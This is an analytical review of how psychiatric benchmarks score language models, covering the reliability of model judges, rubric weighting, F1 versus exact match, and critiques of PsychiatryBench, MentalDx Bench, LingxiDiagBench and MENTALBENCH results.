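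The answer matches five of the reference's six points. Under PsychiatryBench's treatment prompt, an answer scores 75 if it has the correct main treatment and most of the other important elements, and 90 if it is very close to the reference. A judge that mainly looks for overlap would give 75 or 90. A judge that recognises the danger could give 50, the score for significant inaccuracies, but a vague and harmless plan could also get 50. The treatment prompt has no rule about unsafe advice, whereas the prompt for management plans includes an instruction to lower the score for it.

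With weighted criteria, the result might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends sertraline or a similar drug | 4 | Yes |
| Gives a suitable starting dose | 2 | Yes |
| Offers cognitive behavioural therapy | 4 | Yes |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts and makes a safety plan | 5 | Yes |
| Arranges a review within two weeks | 3 | Yes |
| Waits two weeks after the last dose of phenelzine | 7 | No |
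| Starts sertraline before the two weeks are over | −10 | Yes |

The answer earns 18 points and loses 10, which leaves 8 out of 25, or 32%. An answer that left the starting date open would get 72%. If each of the six positive criteria were worth one point and there were no penalty, the dangerous answer would score 83%. Its low score therefore depends on the weights and the penalty, and whoever writes the criteria has to think of the interaction.

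Averaging can hide a dangerous answer even when that answer gets a low score. If 99 answers score 90 and the dangerous one scores 32, the mean is 89.4. Testers should therefore count dangerous answers and report the number separately.

### How well model judges agree with clinicians

Language models are already commonly used to score answers in this field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 18 studies on mental and behavioural health, a third of the studies it found on clinical decision support. But most of the evidence on agreement concerns replies to people in distress, so it applies only indirectly to textbook diagnoses and treatment plans.

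LLM judges do best on narrow, concrete questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis, using seven yes-or-no criteria. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but the judges' majority vote reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion. The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study doesn't directly measure agreement with clinicians.

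Narrower questions seem to help both clinicians and model judges score consistently. *VERA-MH* (2026) is a test of safety in simulated mental health conversations. To raise agreement, its developers narrowed the questions and arranged them as a flow chart. The paper reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians and at least 0.77 between clinicians and model judges.

Broad qualities such as empathy are harder to judge. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* also had four model judges rate the same conversations as its human experts. On a five-point scale, the judges rated empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the experts did. Their rankings of the models closely matched the experts' on quality of guidance, with ICCs between 0.85 and 0.95, but on safety the ICCs ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The experts gave all nine models average safety ratings between 4.46 and 4.96, so there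 were only small differences to rank. The study compared each model's average over many conversations, and a judge can get averages right while misjudging many individual answers.

Other studies also find safety difficult to judge. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual clinicians about which reply was better overall at least as often as the clinicians agreed with each other, but it agreed with them less often than they agreed with each other about which reply was safer. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which covers general health assistants, the judges' and clinicians' safety ratings were within one level of each other 79% of the time, the lowest rate among six qualities.

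Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The majority vote in Reese and colleagues' study scored 0.74, slightly below Gemini alone. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of replies to users in crisis as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. Averaging their scores would carry part of Gemini's leniency into the result. A psychologist's ratings suggested that Gemini was far too lenient on these replies, but there was only one psychologist, who had also helped design the test.

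The evidence supports using judges to check specific facts and roughly compare models, but not using a single 0 to 100 score to measure whether a treatment plan is safe.

### A checklist for validating a judge

1. Draw a sample of answers from every task type and from both strong and weak models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports 77% agreement between a judge and an expert on adolescent mental health scenarios, but with only 30 items the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. With 200 answers, the margin would be about six points either way.

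2. Have at least three clinicians score the sample independently, without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided. They should not be the people who wrote the criteria. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians did this for 159 answers.

3. Measure how well the clinicians agree before looking at the judge. If they disagree about a criterion, rewrite it or split it.

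4. Use a measure that exposes missed errors. If 95 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time and misses every dangerous answer. Its kappa is 0. Another suitable measure is macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses. F1 combines how many of the judge's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, and macro-F1 averages this for "met" and "not met". Here it would be 0.49.

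5. Set the pass mark in advance. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* accepts a judge that does at least as well as the lower quartile of its physicians, or whose 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is risky, because a small sample gives a wide interval and makes it easier to pass.

6. Plant errors. Take good answers, add a dangerous drug combination or remove the suicide risk assessment, and check that the score falls sharply. Then lengthen some answers without adding content and check that the score stays the same.

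7. Choose a judge from a developer with no model in the test. If that isn't possible, score everything again with a second judge and report any change in the ranking. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical test, follows this rule for models that share a developer with its judge.

8. Keep the judge's version, prompt and settings fixed, and repeat the validation if any of them changes. Don't compare scores from different judges, even after adjusting for leniency. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that one judge was more lenient than another on criteria for specific questions but stricter on general ones, so no single correction would work.

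## Testing diagnosis and classification from a written case

A diagnosis is a short answer, so a test of diagnosis often doesn't need a model judge. If the model picks disorders from a fixed list, a program can compare its choice with the reference answer and return the same score every time. That score still depends on what the model reads, how long the list is, how specific the labels are and how many labels one patient can have.

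### Choices in designing the test

Whoever writes a textbook vignette has already separated the relevant details from the irrelevant ones. With an interview transcript, the model has to do this itself, but the transcript omits the patient's facial expressions, tone of voice and movements. A hospital record describes a real patient, but the clinician who wrote it may already have had a diagnosis in mind. A clinician who suspects mania may write "pressured speech" where a colleague would have written "talkative". Testers who use records should therefore delete both the diagnosis and other clues to it, such as a lithium prescription, which strongly suggests bipolar disorder.

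An open question tests whether the model can name the disorder unaided, but someone then has to decide whether "psychotic depression" matches a reference answer of "severe major depressive disorder". A fixed list of disorders removes the need for that decision, but it may include disorders the model would not have named unaided, and it rules out any disorder not on the list.

Labels can be broad categories or specific disorders. With broad categories, some wrong diagnoses are marked correct, and which ones depends on the diagnostic manual. The man described earlier has bipolar I disorder because he once had a manic episode. A model that overlooks the episode will answer major depressive disorder. DSM-5-TR puts the two disorders in separate chapters, so this answer is wrong even at the category level. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, groups both under mood disorders,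 so the same answer is marked correct for the category, although it could lead to the wrong treatment.

Testers must also decide how to handle comorbidity. They can exclude patients with more than one disorder, ask only for the principal diagnosis, or let the model give several labels. Excluding these patients makes the reference answers more reliable but leaves out many of the people psychiatrists see. Allowing several labels is closer to clinical practice but harder to score.

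### Exact match and F1 on three cases

Suppose a model classifies three patients:

| Case | Reference answer | Model's answer | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major depressive disorder | Major depressive disorder | Yes |
| B | PTSD and major depressive disorder | PTSD | No |
| C | Generalized anxiety disorder | Generalized anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder | No |

The model got one of the three cases exactly right, so its exact-match accuracy is 33%. It missed a comorbid depression in case B and added one in case C. It would have scored the same if it had answered "schizophrenia" in both cases.

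F1 gives credit for partly correct answers. The tester first calculates it for each disorder, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The model diagnosed major depression twice and was right once, so its precision is 0.5. It found one of the two patients who had major depression, so its recall is also 0.5, and its F1 for the disorder is 0.5. PTSD and generalized anxiety disorder each have an F1 of 1.

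A weighted average of these figures counts major depression twice, because it appears twice in the reference answers: (2 × 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The macro average counts every disorder once and comes to 0.83. A paper that reports "F1" should specify which average it uses, since a model that does well on common disorders and badly on rare ones will score much higher on the weighted average.

PsychiatryBench uses the weighted average, but the formula Fouda and colleagues print needs correcting. It weights each disorder by the share of cases that have it, and those shares add up to more than 1 when patients have several disorders. In this example, the formula would give a perfect score of 1.0 despite two faulty answers. Standard software divides by the total number of labels instead, and the team presumably used such software.

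Neither measure distinguishes a missed disorder from an added one. A tester can count each separately, and the counts are easier for a clinician to interpret than an F1 score.

### PsychiatryBench: free answers and fixed lists

PsychiatryBench tests diagnosis in both ways. A model judge scores the free answers in its diagnosis task, while its classification task offers two lists based on DSM-5-TR, one of broad categories and one of specific disorders. The table shows eight of the fifteen models:

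| Model | Free-text diagnosis, similarity score | Categories, F1 | Categories, exact match | Specific disorders, F1 | Specific disorders, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking mode | 89.9 | 0.73 | 55% | 0.40 | 33% |
| GPT-5, thinking mode | 88.2 | 0.75 | 59% | 0.52 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0 | 0.60 | 26% | 0.42 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking mode | 85.0 | 0.60 | 26% | 0.37 | 14% |
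| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2 | 0.72 | 54% | 0.50 | 44% |
| MedGemma | 79.4 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.69 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0 | 0.68 | 47% | 0.44 | 36% |
| GPT-oss | 70.8 | 0.68 | 53% | 0.46 | 39% |

The fifteen models scored between 70.8 and 89.9 on free-text diagnosis, while exact match peaked at 59% for categories and 45% for specific disorders. The two scoring methods treat partly correct answers differently, so the gap doesn't show that fixed lists halve a model's diagnostic ability. An answer that names the main diagnosis but misses a comorbid one can get 75 from the judge but zero under exact match.

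The models also rank differently on the two tasks. GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, came last on free-text diagnosis but fourth on exact match for both categories and specific disorders. Across the fifteen models, the correlation between the free-text score and exact match on specific disorders is about −0.1, so one barely predicts the other. This may be partly because the judge rewards full, well-explained answers, while exact match rewards models that give the expected number of labels.

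Switching on thinking mode raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's free-text score by 7 points but lowered its exact match on specific disorders from 36% to 14%. Its F1 fell much less, from 0.44 to 0.37. Adding extra labels to otherwise correct answers would produce this pattern, but Fouda and colleagues don't report how many labels each model gave.

The results for MedGemma, Google's open medical model, look odd. It is the only model with a higher F1 on specific disorders than on categories, and its score of 0.69 is far above the next best, GPT-5's 0.52. The version published in April 2026 has the same figures as the preprint, and Fouda and colleagues attribute them to medical training.

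A simpler explanation is that someone swapped the two columns. Exchanging them would give MedGemma 0.55 and 34% on specific disorders, and 0.69 and 45% on categories, the same category scores as Claude Sonnet 4. If the figures are correct as printed, MedGemma gave exactly the right disorders but not the right categories in at least 11% of cases. That is possible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also has an exact match five points higher on specific disorders than on categories. But until the team checks its raw output, MedGemma's result is weak evidence that medical models are better at telling similar disorders apart.

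### Hospital records: MentalDx Bench and PsychBench

PsychiatryBench's pattern might hold only for textbook cases, so it helps that other teams have used real patients' records. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MentalDx Bench, a set of 712 hospital records covering 76 disorders in 16 ICD-11 categories. Each record contains the main complaint, history, examination findings and test results. Two senior psychiatrists labelled every case independently, agreeing with a kappa above 0.8, and met to settle disagreements. The team had already removed patients with comorbid disorders, incomplete workups or ambiguous conclusions.

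The model sees the list of categories and disorders and picks one of each. Since every patient has only one disorder, a missed or added comorbidity can't lower the score. Sun and colleagues tested eighteen models, including these:

| Model | Correct category | Correct disorder | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.2% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
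| Qwen3-Max | 83.1% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.0% | 42.8% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.5% | 14.7% | 11.0% |

Every model did worse on disorders than on categories. Out of 100 patients, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right for about 58, chose the right category but the wrong disorder for 23, and got the category wrong for the other 19. MedGemma scored 24 points lower on disorders than on categories, like most other models, and it named the right disorder under the wrong category in only 3% of cases. These findings make its PsychiatryBench result look even more like an error.

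Accuracy varied widely between groups of disorders, which the averages don't show. Going by the published percentages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the disorder in 64 of 72 patients with anxiety disorders and 35 of 40 in the obsessive-compulsive group, but only 39 of 97 with mood disorders and 22 of 64 with schizophrenia or related psychotic disorders. None of the eighteen models reached 50% in either of the last two groups, which include some of the most common and most serious illnesses that psychiatrists treat. The overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients. MentalDx Bench is designed to balance disorders, and the score would be much lower on a ward full of people with psychosis.

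*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen older models on 300 records from three psychiatric centres in northern, central and southern China. An expert committee supplied the reference answers. Besides diagnosis, the benchmark covers writing clinical notes, choosing medication and managing long-term illness. For the principal diagnosis, the model had to choose from 77 ICD-10 codes, many of which differ only in subtype or severity. GPT-4 scored highest with 56.1%, and the average was 48.5%.

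These percentages probably include partial credit. If each case scored either 0 or 100, an average of 56 would have a standard deviation of about 50, but the paper reports 40. So GPT-4 did not necessarily give the right code to 56% of patients.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the models' diagnostic errors by cause. In 64% of errors, the model misjudged symptoms, for example by missing psychotic symptoms or confusing depressive and manic symptoms in bipolar disorder. Another 18% concerned the course of the illness, mainly whether a depression was a first episode or a recurrence, and 11% concerned severity. Missing a psychosis matters a great deal for treatment, but a wrong severity code may not, so a test that uses a list of subtypes should ideally score the disorder and its severity separately.

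### LingxiDiagBench: depression, anxiety or both

Depression and anxiety often occur together, and clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed poorly on both. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LingxiDiagBench*, built a test around this distinction. In its static version, the model reads a complete consultation in Chinese and makes a diagnosis at three levels of difficulty:

1. Choose between depression and anxiety, for patients who have only one of them.
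2. Choose between depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, and anything else.
3. Give one or two codes from twelve ICD-10 groups, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and sleep disorders.

The team ran these tests on two sets of consultations. The first comes from 1,709 real outpatients at the Shanghai Mental Health Center. For the second, the team generated 16,000 artificial patient records with roughly the same mix of ages and diagnoses as the real patients, had language models act out each consultation, and kept 1,000 of them for testing.

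As a comparison, Xu and colleagues trained simple classifiers that only count words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other consultations. The table shows the best result of each kind:

| Task | Synthetic, language model | Synthetic, word counts | Real, language model | Real, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or anxiety | 85.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 75.3% | 88.7% (Qwen3 4B) | 78.7% |
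| Four options | 47.0% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 47.9% | 52.4% (Qwen3 32B) | 42.6% |
| Twelve groups, all codes correct | 40.9% (GPT-5 Mini) | 31.5% | 24.7% (Baichuan-M2 32B) | 32.0% |
| Twelve groups, first code correct | 49.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 49.6% | 52.2% (Qwen3 4B) | 44.2% |

The paper's abstract instead reports 92.3%, 43.0% and 28.5%, which come from live consultations where the model questions a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. The abstract describes 43.0% as the accuracy of recognising comorbid depression and anxiety, but it is the accuracy over all four options, so the models may have recognised a higher or lower share of comorbid patients.

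Language models clearly beat word counts at separating depression from anxiety. On the harder tasks, they led by 8 to 10 points in three of the six comparisons, came within a point of the classifiers in two, and fell 7 points behind in the other. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, which learned from labelled examples how often each diagnosis occurs and how these doctors use the codes, while the language models had no examples. Even so, scores of 49% or 52% are not impressive, because a program that always answered "depressive episode" would get the first code right about 35% of the time in both datasets.

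The twelve-group results also show how much exact match depends on the number of codes a model gives. The reference answer usually has one code. Qwen3 4B got its first code right in 47.5% of the synthetic cases, but only 2.1% of its full answers were correct, presumably because it nearly always added a second code. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally accurate on the first code, at 48.7% and 49.2%, but scored 40.9% and 17.2% on the full answer, so the full-answer scores alone would make GPT-5 Mini look far better at diagnosis.

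GPT-oss 20B got the first code right in 46.3% of synthetic cases and 5.0% of real ones, although it did well on the real patients when the choice was between depression and anxiety. A drop that large usually means that the scoring program couldn't read the answers, so the 5.0% probably has nothing to do with diagnosis. Reporting the share of unreadable answers next to each score would show whether this happened.

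LingxiDiagBench partly protects against contamination. According to its *About the benchmark*, the team never releases the real consultations or a hidden part of the synthetic set, and runs each new model itself. A model hosted on its developer's servers must still receive the cases to answer them, so the protection is strongest for models the team can run on its own machines.

### Rating symptoms before making a diagnosis

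Misjudged symptoms caused most diagnostic errors in PsychBench, which is a reason to test symptom assessment separately. Lenz and colleagues did this in a comparison with 108 clinicians, published in July 2026. A trained actor improvised three interviews with psychiatrists, playing a patient with depression in one, mania in another and schizophrenia in the third. The raters marked each of 100 symptoms on a standard German checklist as absent, present or impossible to assess from the interview. Three senior psychiatrists watched the videos and agreed on the reference ratings.

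GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the ten models, each matching the reference on 72% of the ratings. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead of the average clinician in each interview:

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% |
| Mania | 76% | 68% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the clinicians were still in training, and half had three years' experience or less, so the results don't show how the models compare with experienced psychiatrists. Lenz and colleagues also picked the best of ten models and several set-ups after seeing the results, which they acknowledge inflates the winner's score. The average for all ten models was between 61% and 63%, below the clinicians.

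The clinicians watched the videos, while the models read only transcripts, and this affected the kinds of errors they made. Clinicians tended to give a definite answer even when the interview didn't contain enough information. GPT-5.1 tended to mark symptoms as impossible to assess when the experts had found them absent. For nine symptoms that a rater has to see or hear, such as restlessness or blunted emotional expression, it chose "impossible to assess" 63% of the time. That is often the right answer for someone with only a transcript, but it counted as an error because the experts had seen the video. Without those nine symptoms, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the schizophrenia interview rises from 60% to 66%.

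So the best models of late 2025 could extract symptoms from a conversation about as well as a junior clinician. This doesn't contradict PsychBench, which tested older models on long hospital histories. But it suggests that strong models may no longer fall furthest behind in reading symptoms, at least when the interview is systematic and the model has a checklist of every symptom to look for, which a diagnostic question doesn't provide.

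### Why accuracy falls on specific disorders

Lucky guesses are less likely with a longer list, but this explains less than one point of the 21-point fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from categories to disorders in MentalDx Bench. A blind guess is right 6% of the time for a category and 1% for a disorder. If the model knows the answer for some patients and guesses blindly for the rest, removing its lucky guesses leaves scores of 79.5% for categories and 59.2% for disorders.

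PsychBench includes a second comparison, in which the models' average score on the principal diagnosis was 48.5% when they chose from 77 specific codes and 48.4% when they chose from 26 broad groups. These scores don't isolate the effect of the list's length, because the tasks differed in other ways. The task with 26 groups also required the model to write a differential diagnosis. The spread of the scores suggests that this task gave little partial credit, while the task with 77 codes gave more. Stricter marking could have cancelled out the benefit of an easier choice.

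In LingxiDiagBench, the two-option and four-option tasks differ in their patients as well as their options. The choice between depression and anxiety excludes patients who have both or neither, while the four-option task includes them. Some of the fall from 85% to 47% must come from these harder patients. Xu and colleagues could measure how much by reporting the four-option results separately for patients with only depression or only anxiety.

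Unreliable labels are a more serious problem, though more so in some tests than in others. In MentalDx Bench, a kappa of 0.8 with this many disorders means the two psychiatrists agreed on roughly 80% of cases. If each prevailed in half of the disagreements, either one alone would match the final label about 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it 60% of the time, so unreliable labels can explain only a minority of its errors. The labels are this reliable because the benchmark excludes ambiguous and comorbid cases, so it doesn't measure how well models diagnose such patients.

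The labels in LingxiDiagBench are more open to doubt. Its prompt applies the mixed option both to patients whose depression and anxiety each meet the diagnostic requirements and to very different patients, whose symptoms fall short of either diagnosis. The twelve groups include "unspecified mood disorder", which a doctor uses when there isn't enough information for anything more precise, and a code for counselling. Whether a doctor chooses one of these may depend as much on habit as on the patient. On the synthetic consultations, the best language models and word-count classifiers score nearly the same, between 47% and 50%, both on the four options and on the first of the twelve-group codes. Since such different methods get such similar scores, those consultations may not contain enough information to recover the label. On the real consultations, language models scored 8 to 10 points higher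 than the classifiers on the same two measures, so there is less evidence of such a limit.

For PsychiatryBench, Fouda and colleagues had to translate the casebooks' diagnoses into DSM-5-TR terms. They used at least one book from 2009, before DSM-5 existed, so some of the original diagnoses may not have an exact equivalent. A psychiatrist checked the two lists, but the paper reports no measure of agreement on the labels for individual cases. Readers therefore cannot tell how far above 45% a perfect clinician would score.

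Giving everyone the same text doesn't remove disagreement either. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, two clinicians who watched the same video gave a symptom the same rating only 65% of the time. Anyone building a diagnosis test should also give it to several psychiatrists who didn't write the labels, and publish their scores next to the models'.

The remaining explanation is weak discrimination, meaning that models fail to tell similar disorders apart. The best evidence for this comes from MentalDx Bench, where the labels are fairly reliable and comorbidity is not a factor. All eighteen models were given the same records and the same list, yet their accuracy on disorders ranged from 11% to 60%, which means that much of the error must come from the models. Stronger models are now in use and may make fewer of these errors.

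Sun and colleagues asked twelve psychiatrists to review 360 wrong answers, twenty from each model. Faulty inference accounted for 25% of the errors, failure to identify the disorder for 22% and overlooked symptoms for 21%. The team concludes that models link keywords to diagnoses instead of forming hypotheses and ruling them out. The review is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Each psychiatrist assessed a separate batch of 30 errors, so we don't know whether another would have classified them the same way, and the sample included as many errors from weak models as from strong ones.

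A tester could separate the effect of list length from the effect of similar options by keeping the same patients and changing only the wrong answers. For a patient with bipolar II disorder, one four-option list might include schizophrenia, anorexia and panic disorder as the wrong answers, and another might include bipolar I disorder, cyclothymia and recurrent depression. If accuracy is high on the first list and low on the second, the model has trouble telling similar disorders apart. A third list with all 76 disorders would then show how much length adds to the difficulty.

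## Knowing the diagnostic criteria and applying them

A language model may diagnose bipolar I disorder in a patient with bipolar II because it lacks knowledge of how hypomania differs from mania, or because it fails to apply that knowledge to the patient. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so a tester has to change either the information the model has or the decision it has to make, and keep everything else the same.

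The most direct method is to pair each case with a recall question about the rule that decides it. For the depressed man who had ten days of mania four years ago, the tester asks in a separate conversation whether someone who has had a manic episode can have major depressive disorder. If the model answers no but still gives the man that diagnosis, it recalled the rule but didn't apply it to his case.

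A tester can also put the rule in the prompt and see whether the error disappears, as a team in San Francisco did with experts' rules. Another option is to keep the case the same and simplify the question, as Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) did in *MENTALBENCH*.

### How MentalBench generates its cases

Song and colleagues started from diagnostic rules instead of patients. They turned the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into a database of required symptoms, minimum counts and durations. It also has 87 entries on disorders that are easily confused, each with a feature that raises the possibility of a second disorder and a rule for choosing between the two. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist checked the rules and the symptom profiles that the team drew from them. Language models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families then wrote the profiles up as 24,750 cases:

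| Type of case | Cases | What the text contains | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete chart | 1,725 | A clinician's summary that meets all the criteria for one disorder | That disorder |
| Patient narrative | 3,450 | A first-person account with the core symptoms, but often fewer than the criteria require | That disorder |
| Ambiguous | 6,525 | A patient narrative with a feature that suggests a second disorder | Both disorders |
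| Settled | 13,050 | The same kind of narrative, plus the detail that decides between the two | One of the two |

Each case has four options. The team wrote up each of the benchmark's 1,650 profiles fifteen times, using three models and five invented patients, so the cases are less varied than their number suggests. The advantage of this method is that testers know which fact makes an answer right and can add or remove it.

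### From an ambiguous case to a settled one

One published profile describes a patient who for five months has had a depressed mood, agitation or slowing, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. To make the case ambiguous, the team adds "Presence of Manic Symptoms" to the instructions for the model that writes the text. The answer options are major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder, persistent depressive disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The reference answer is the first two.

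The team settles the case by adding a rule, which has two versions. In one, the manic-like symptoms don't amount to a manic episode and the patient has never had one, so the answer is major depressive disorder. In the other, the patient meets the criteria for a manic episode or has had one before, so the answer is bipolar I disorder. A model that applies the criteria should give two diagnoses for the ambiguous text and one for each version with a rule added.

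The example doesn't quite follow DSM-5, because the patient has four depressive symptoms and major depressive disorder requires five. The team built the settled cases on profiles it had deliberately left incomplete, so a model that counts symptoms strictly could reject the reference answer.

The bigger problem with the ambiguous version is that it expects two diagnoses that a patient can't have together. A manic episode rules out major depressive disorder, so "both" is right only if the question is which diagnoses remain possible. But the prompt asks for one or more "applicable" answers and leaves the model to decide whether one or several are correct. A model that takes this to mean "what does the patient have?" has good reason to choose only one diagnosis, which scores zero. Major depressive disorder and adjustment disorder present the same problem, since the benchmark's own rule assigns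 a patient to one or the other depending on whether the criteria for a depressive episode are met.

### Too many diagnoses or too few

The table shows the exact-match accuracy of eight of the 22 models, as percentages:

| Model | Complete chart | Patient narrative | Ambiguous | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 |
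| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0 | 88.5 | 9.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 80.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.9 | 84.1 | 52.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.7 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 2.5 |

The first five are closed models, available only through a company's service. They did much better on settled cases than on ambiguous ones, except GPT-4o, where the gap was small. Most open models, which anyone can download, did better on ambiguous cases. A model that always gave both plausible disorders would score 100% on ambiguous cases and 0% on settled ones, and Qwen3 8B comes fairly close to that pattern. A high score on one type of case is therefore hard to interpret without the score on the other type.

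Song and colleagues conclude that closed models commit to a single diagnosis too readily and open models keep too many. This is fair for the ambiguous cases, but closed models also gave too many diagnoses on the settled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, included the right diagnosis in 92.6% of settled cases and gave it alone in 74.8%, so in about 18% it added another diagnosis to the right one.

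That 18% is slightly more than the 15% of ambiguous cases in which Claude gave both reference diagnoses. The corresponding figures are 24% and 22% for GPT-5.1, and 34% and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three models seem to have given a second diagnosis about as often in settled cases as in ambiguous ones. Gemma 3 27B added a diagnosis in 87% of settled cases. It may have reacted to any mention of a second disorder's symptoms, which a settled narrative has to include to rule that disorder out.

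A better test of whether models detect the deciding detail would require a probability for each disorder. The tester could then check whether the second disorder's probability falls when the text rules it out. A cautious model and a decisive one could both pass, which isn't possible with exact-match scoring.

The overall score is also hard to interpret because the benchmark contains twice as many settled cases as ambiguous ones. A model that gave only one diagnosis per case, always a correct one, would score 74% overall while failing every ambiguous case. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.7%.

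### Telling the model that there is one answer

In the most informative experiment, Song and colleagues used only the settled cases and asked the same questions with three different instructions: select all the diagnoses that apply, select one or more, or select the single best answer. All the models they compared did much better when they had to choose a single answer.

The instruction contains no psychiatric information, such as the fact that a manic episode lasts at least a week, so a model that chooses correctly under it must already have had some of the relevant knowledge. If the same model gives both disorders under the looser instruction, the reason is probably not only that it doesn't know the criteria. This is the main argument that a model can know the facts and still fail at diagnosis.

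The argument's strength depends on the single-answer scores, which the paper plots without printing the numbers. Some improvement would come from luck, because two of the four options are deliberately weak and the choice is usually between two disorders. If Gemma 3 27B had guessed at random between the two whenever it had previously given both, its score would have risen from 9% to about 53%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have reached about 84%. Only scores above these levels show that a model could tell the disorders apart.

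Choosing the better of two diagnoses also takes less knowledge than deciding whether a patient meets the criteria for either. A model may have learned that elation and overspending suggest bipolar disorder without knowing how many symptoms a manic episode requires. It could pick the right disorder if told to choose, but it wouldn't know enough to rule out the other. So the experiment is good evidence that models know which diagnosis the details suggest, but weaker evidence that they know the exact criteria.

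The prompts also differ in wording, since the single-answer prompt asks for the "most likely diagnosis" and the prompt for several answers asks which diagnoses are "consistent with" the patient's presentation. A depressed patient with a few manic-like symptoms most likely has major depressive disorder, but a careful reader might also call the presentation consistent with bipolar disorder. Asking the same question in both prompts and adding only "Exactly one option is correct." to the single-answer prompt would isolate the effect of knowing the number of answers.

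### Problems with the cases

Song and colleagues call models' errors on the ambiguous cases a failure of calibration, meaning that models don't match the number of diagnoses to the evidence. But the instructions for writing these cases specify that the patient "LACKS definitive criteria for either" disorder. A psychiatrist with so little information might decline to diagnose and ask more questions. The benchmark doesn't offer that option, and every ambiguous case has exactly two right answers.

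At least two of the three ambiguous examples printed in the paper don't contain the intended ambiguity. In one, the reference answer is schizophrenia and PTSD, and the model that wrote the text was told to include a traumatic event. The patient describes a colleague who sends him secret signs of love and a feeling of insects under his skin, but no trauma. In another, the answer is generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient worries about the restaurant, money and family illness and has sore muscles, but he has no compulsions and isn't stuck on any single thought. A model that answered only "generalized anxiety disorder" would lose the mark for giving too few diagnoses, although many clinicians would probably agree with it.

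Three examples can't show how common this is, but they make the low scores of closed models on ambiguous cases hard to interpret. The experts' ratings don't resolve the doubt. The psychiatrist and the psychologist rated how well the text supported the reference answer in 220 cases, 87 of them ambiguous, and gave average scores of 4.70 and 4.36 out of 5. They rated the ambiguous cases lower than the rest. The scale suits these cases poorly, because a case earns a 5 only if it supports the diagnosis "without ambiguity".

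The printed narratives for schizophrenia also mention only about two months of symptoms, but the diagnosis requires six. Schizophreniform disorder would fit better, but it isn't among the 23 disorders. When the options include schizophrenia and psychotic depression, a model has to ignore the six-month rule to choose the answer marked correct.

Language models wrote all the cases, so each model might have done better on cases from its own family. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B on cases from each family, and each model's accuracy varied by less than two points. That rules out a large advantage for a model's own family. It doesn't show that the cases resemble what patients say, and all three families may share writing habits, such as mentioning every symptom on the list within 200 words.

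The paper also describes performance as "collapsing" between complete charts and patient narratives, which exaggerates the drop for larger models. The seven closed models and the five open ones with at least 32 billion parameters lost 3.7 points on average. Two of these twelve, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, improved, and the other ten lost 6.8 points on average. Smaller general-purpose models lost about 12.5 points on average, which is substantial, but most of them still scored above 70%.

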